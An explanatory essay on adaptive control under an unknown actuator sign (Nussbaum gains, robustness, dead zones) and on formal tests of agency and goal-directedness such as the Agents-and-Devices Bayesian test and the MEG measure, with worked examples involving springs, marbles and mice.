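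A spring is hard to connect backwards. A lever with equal arms between the spring and the mass turns a pull to the left at one end into a push to the right at the other, but it also reverses displacements. When the mass is at x, the spring's end is at −x, so the spring pulls that end with a force of +kx. The lever turns this into a force of −kx on the mass, which returns to its target as before.

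The lever reversed the effect of the spring's force on the mass, but it also changed the spring's extension at each position of the mass. The force the spring exerts at each position therefore changed from −kx to +kx, and if we describe the spring by that rule, it has adapted. To reverse only the effect of the force, we could have a gauge read the spring's tension and a motor push the mass the opposite way with twice the spring's force. The mass would then move farther and farther from equilibrium, so the spring fails this test.

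A controller that doesn't know which way its motor is connected has to find out. *Funnel control of nonlinear systems* (2020) recounts that Morse conjectured that no smooth adaptive controller could stabilize every linear system of a certain class without knowing the sign. Roger Nussbaum disproved the conjecture in 1983. Berger, Ilchmann and Ryan (2025), in *Some Remarks on Positive/Negative Feedback*, give the simplest version of the solution. For the earlier example x' = bu, with b equal to 1 or −1, the controller uses

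u = N(k)x, with k' = x².

The number k grows while there is an error. N(k) swings between positive and negative values of increasing size, so the controller pushes in one direction and then, if the error persists, in the other. *Funnel control* (2023) gives the example N(k) = k² cos k.

The proof takes only a few lines. Since xx' = bN(k)x² = bN(k)k', integrating from k = 0 gives

½x² = ½x(0)² + b(k² sin k + 2k cos k − 2 sin k).

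The bracket swings between ever larger positive and negative values, so for either sign of b, the right-hand side reaches zero at some k. The left-hand side can't be negative, so k can't pass that value. Since k only grows, it must level off, and because k' = x², the error x must go to zero.

Suppose x starts at 0.9. If b = −1, the controller pushes x in the right direction from the start, and x goes straight to zero. If b = 1, x first grows to 1.32 and then returns to zero. The controller's final gain N(k) is about 0.43 in the first case and −3.1 in the second, so the sign of the gain has adapted to the sign of b.

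The formulas for u and k' stay the same, and only k changes. The controller's rule has adapted if k is part of it, but if k is an observation stored in memory, the controller has followed one fixed rule throughout. The claim about trained policies has the same ambiguity, because a policy that no longer changes could still adapt its actions if it remembers enough about their effects.

Succeeding with either wiring also doesn't prove that a controller has learned anything. Berger and colleagues construct a system whose response to an input v contains the term v sin(ln(1 + |v|)), which changes sign repeatedly as v increases. Their controller has no memory. It pushes harder as the state nears limits that narrow over time, and this keeps the state within them. Whichever sign the feedback has, some strength of push eventually has the right effect. Berger and colleagues concede that the example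 may seem artificial, but it shows that we have to check whether the behaviour changed as well as whether the system reached its target.

### Adapting is not the same as being robust

Nussbaum's controller can be less robust than a marble. Suppose that b = −1, the state starts at its target with k = 0, and a constant push d acts on it, however small:

x' = −N(k)x + d.

The state can't stay at zero while the push lasts, so k keeps growing. Eventually N(k) becomes negative and the controller drives the state away from the target. By the energy argument above, x reaches at least 6.4 while k goes from π/2 to 3π/2, and at least 18.9 the next time N(k) is negative. These excursions grow without limit, so the controlled system isn't input-to-state stable, whereas the same push moves the marble in honey by only d.

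One remedy is a dead zone, in which the controller stops adjusting its gain once the error is small enough. *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control* (2024) proves that one such design eventually brings the state within a chosen distance of the target under any bounded disturbance, without the gain growing forever. *DADS Under Unknown Input Coefficients* (Karafyllis and Krstic, 2025) extends the method to systems in which the actuator's strength is unknown and may vary. These controllers also handle lasting disturbances, but they rely on the actuator's sign being known, so they can't handle a motor that may have been connected backwards.

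Changing the wiring repeatedly causes a different problem. If the motor is reversed after the controller has settled with b = 1 and a gain of −3.1, x grows to about 6.3 before the controller finds the right sign, even if x was almost zero at the reversal. A later second reversal sends x to about 11. *Hybrid Minimum-Seeking in Synergistic Lyapunov Functions* (2024) notes that Nussbaum's approach can perform poorly when the sign changes over time. *Extremum Seeking Nonlinear Regulator with Concurrent Uncertainties in Exosystems and Control Directions* (2023) instead uses extremum seeking, in which a controller keeps adding small oscillations to its action and follows the direction that improves the result.

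### Agent or device?

Another approach leaves the system alone and looks for the best explanation of what it does. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between two ways of predicting behaviour. We can predict a falling stone from physical laws, and a chess player from what the player wants and believes. Orseau and colleagues describe a device by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an agent by a goal that it pursues, with occasional mistakes. They start with equal odds and use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that a system is an agent:

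P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)].

Each likelihood averages over many possible devices or goals.

The test used a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device reacts only to the square in front of it and its own last move, whereas an agent tries to reach one of the balloons. The table gives the negative logarithm of each likelihood, so a lower number means a better explanation. A difference of 1 changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7.

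| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with a probability of 92% |
| Changes destination, if agents keep one goal | 64.5 | 92.1 | Device |
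| Changes destination, if agents may switch goals | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |

The last two rows describe the same path. Whether the triangle counts as an agent on that path depends on the observer's prior assumptions about agents, and Orseau and colleagues accept that the result is subjective in this sense.

Some argue that "wanting to reach the ground" is a poor explanation of a falling stone because it doesn't explain why the path is a parabola. Similarly, wanting to be at the bottom of a bowl doesn't explain why a ball with a damping ratio of 0.05 crosses the bottom about thirty times before its swings shrink to 1% of their original size.

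But friction does minimize a more elaborate cost, made up of speed and effort. An agent with that goal would exert exactly the force −cv, and so would a device with the rule −cv. If the observer gives the two descriptions equal prior weight, the probability that friction is an agent stays at one half, however long the observer watches. Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat on a similar "knife edge", because its rule and its goal are about equally simple to state.

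The method can't distinguish the spring from a motor that imitates it, because both move the same way. Kenton and colleagues similarly object that a method based only on what a system actually does may classify the rock in the pipe as an agent. They add that compression is not very informative when a system has only one simple choice to make, since a description of its behaviour is already as short as any goal that could explain it.

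### How well does a goal predict behaviour?

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the choice between agent and device with a number. They start with a utility function U and predict that the system chooses each action d with a probability proportional to

e^(βU(d)).

At β = 0 the predicted choices are random, and as β grows they approach the best action. The measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), uses the β that best predicts the observed behaviour. MEG is the average logarithm of the predicted probability of that behaviour, minus the same average for random guessing.

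Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is to its left or right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. If the cheese is worth 1 and missing it −1, the best fit is β = ln 2. The average logarithm is

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50,

compared with −0.69 for guessing, so MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, which is the maximum for a choice between two actions.

A marble on a tray that tilts left or right at random always rolls to the lower end. If ending up low has utility 1 and ending up high −1, the marble scores 0.69, the same as the mouse. MEG therefore can't exclude the marble, and MacDermott and colleagues' reasoning gives no obvious grounds for excluding it. They follow Dennett in attributing a goal to a system to the extent that this helps predict its behaviour, and the goal of ending up low predicts the marble's behaviour perfectly.

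Friction would also get the maximum score on MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness. They prove that a policy gets this score if it is the only optimal one, and only friction minimizes the penalty for speed and effort. They recognize the danger that any behaviour will fit some utility function. For example, if the class of utility functions is broad enough, every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed with respect to its own actions. They therefore leave the system's actions out of the variables that the utility depends on. This doesn't exclude friction if those variables include the ball's velocity before and after each step, because the force, which is the action here, can be calculated from the change in velocity.

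The score can also drop to zero if we divide the system differently. Suppose a motor nudges a marble for a few seconds in an infinitely high bowl with friction and one rest point. The marble ends up at the bottom whatever the motor does. If we treat the motor as the part that makes decisions, its score for the goal of getting the marble to the bottom is zero, because MEG is always zero when the decisions can't affect the utility.

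MacDermott and colleagues found a milder version of this effect in a simulated agent that crossed a small grid to reach a goal near a cliff. When they widened the goal from one square to four, MEG for reaching the goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because more ways of behaving would have succeeded. When a program instead searched for the utility function that best explained the behaviour, MEG stayed at about 35, because the agent kept heading for the nearest goal squares.

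The result of Kenton and colleagues' method also depends on the choice of variables. They note that if a model omits the true utility, the method will instead label the variables that lead to it as utilities. MacDermott and colleagues add that the method doesn't determine which variables count as mechanisms, and that the same mouse counts as an agent in one version of the model but not in another. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) treats this kind of dependence as a general feature of agency.

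The two methods can still complement each other. MacDermott and colleagues say MEG's main drawback is that a score may not hold outside the conditions in which it was measured, and they suggest applying MEG after interventions. In the tray example, suppose we add a conveyor that carries whatever reaches one end to the opposite end. The marble still rolls towards the lower end, so the conveyor always carries it to the higher one. Its MEG remains 0.69 because MEG, as defined, gives the same score for always failing as for always succeeding. But MacDermott and colleagues mention a version that is negative when a system does worse than chance, and under that version the marble's score falls to −0.69. A mouse looking for cheese on the same tray could learn to reach the cheese by walking away from it, which would return the mouse's score to 0.69.
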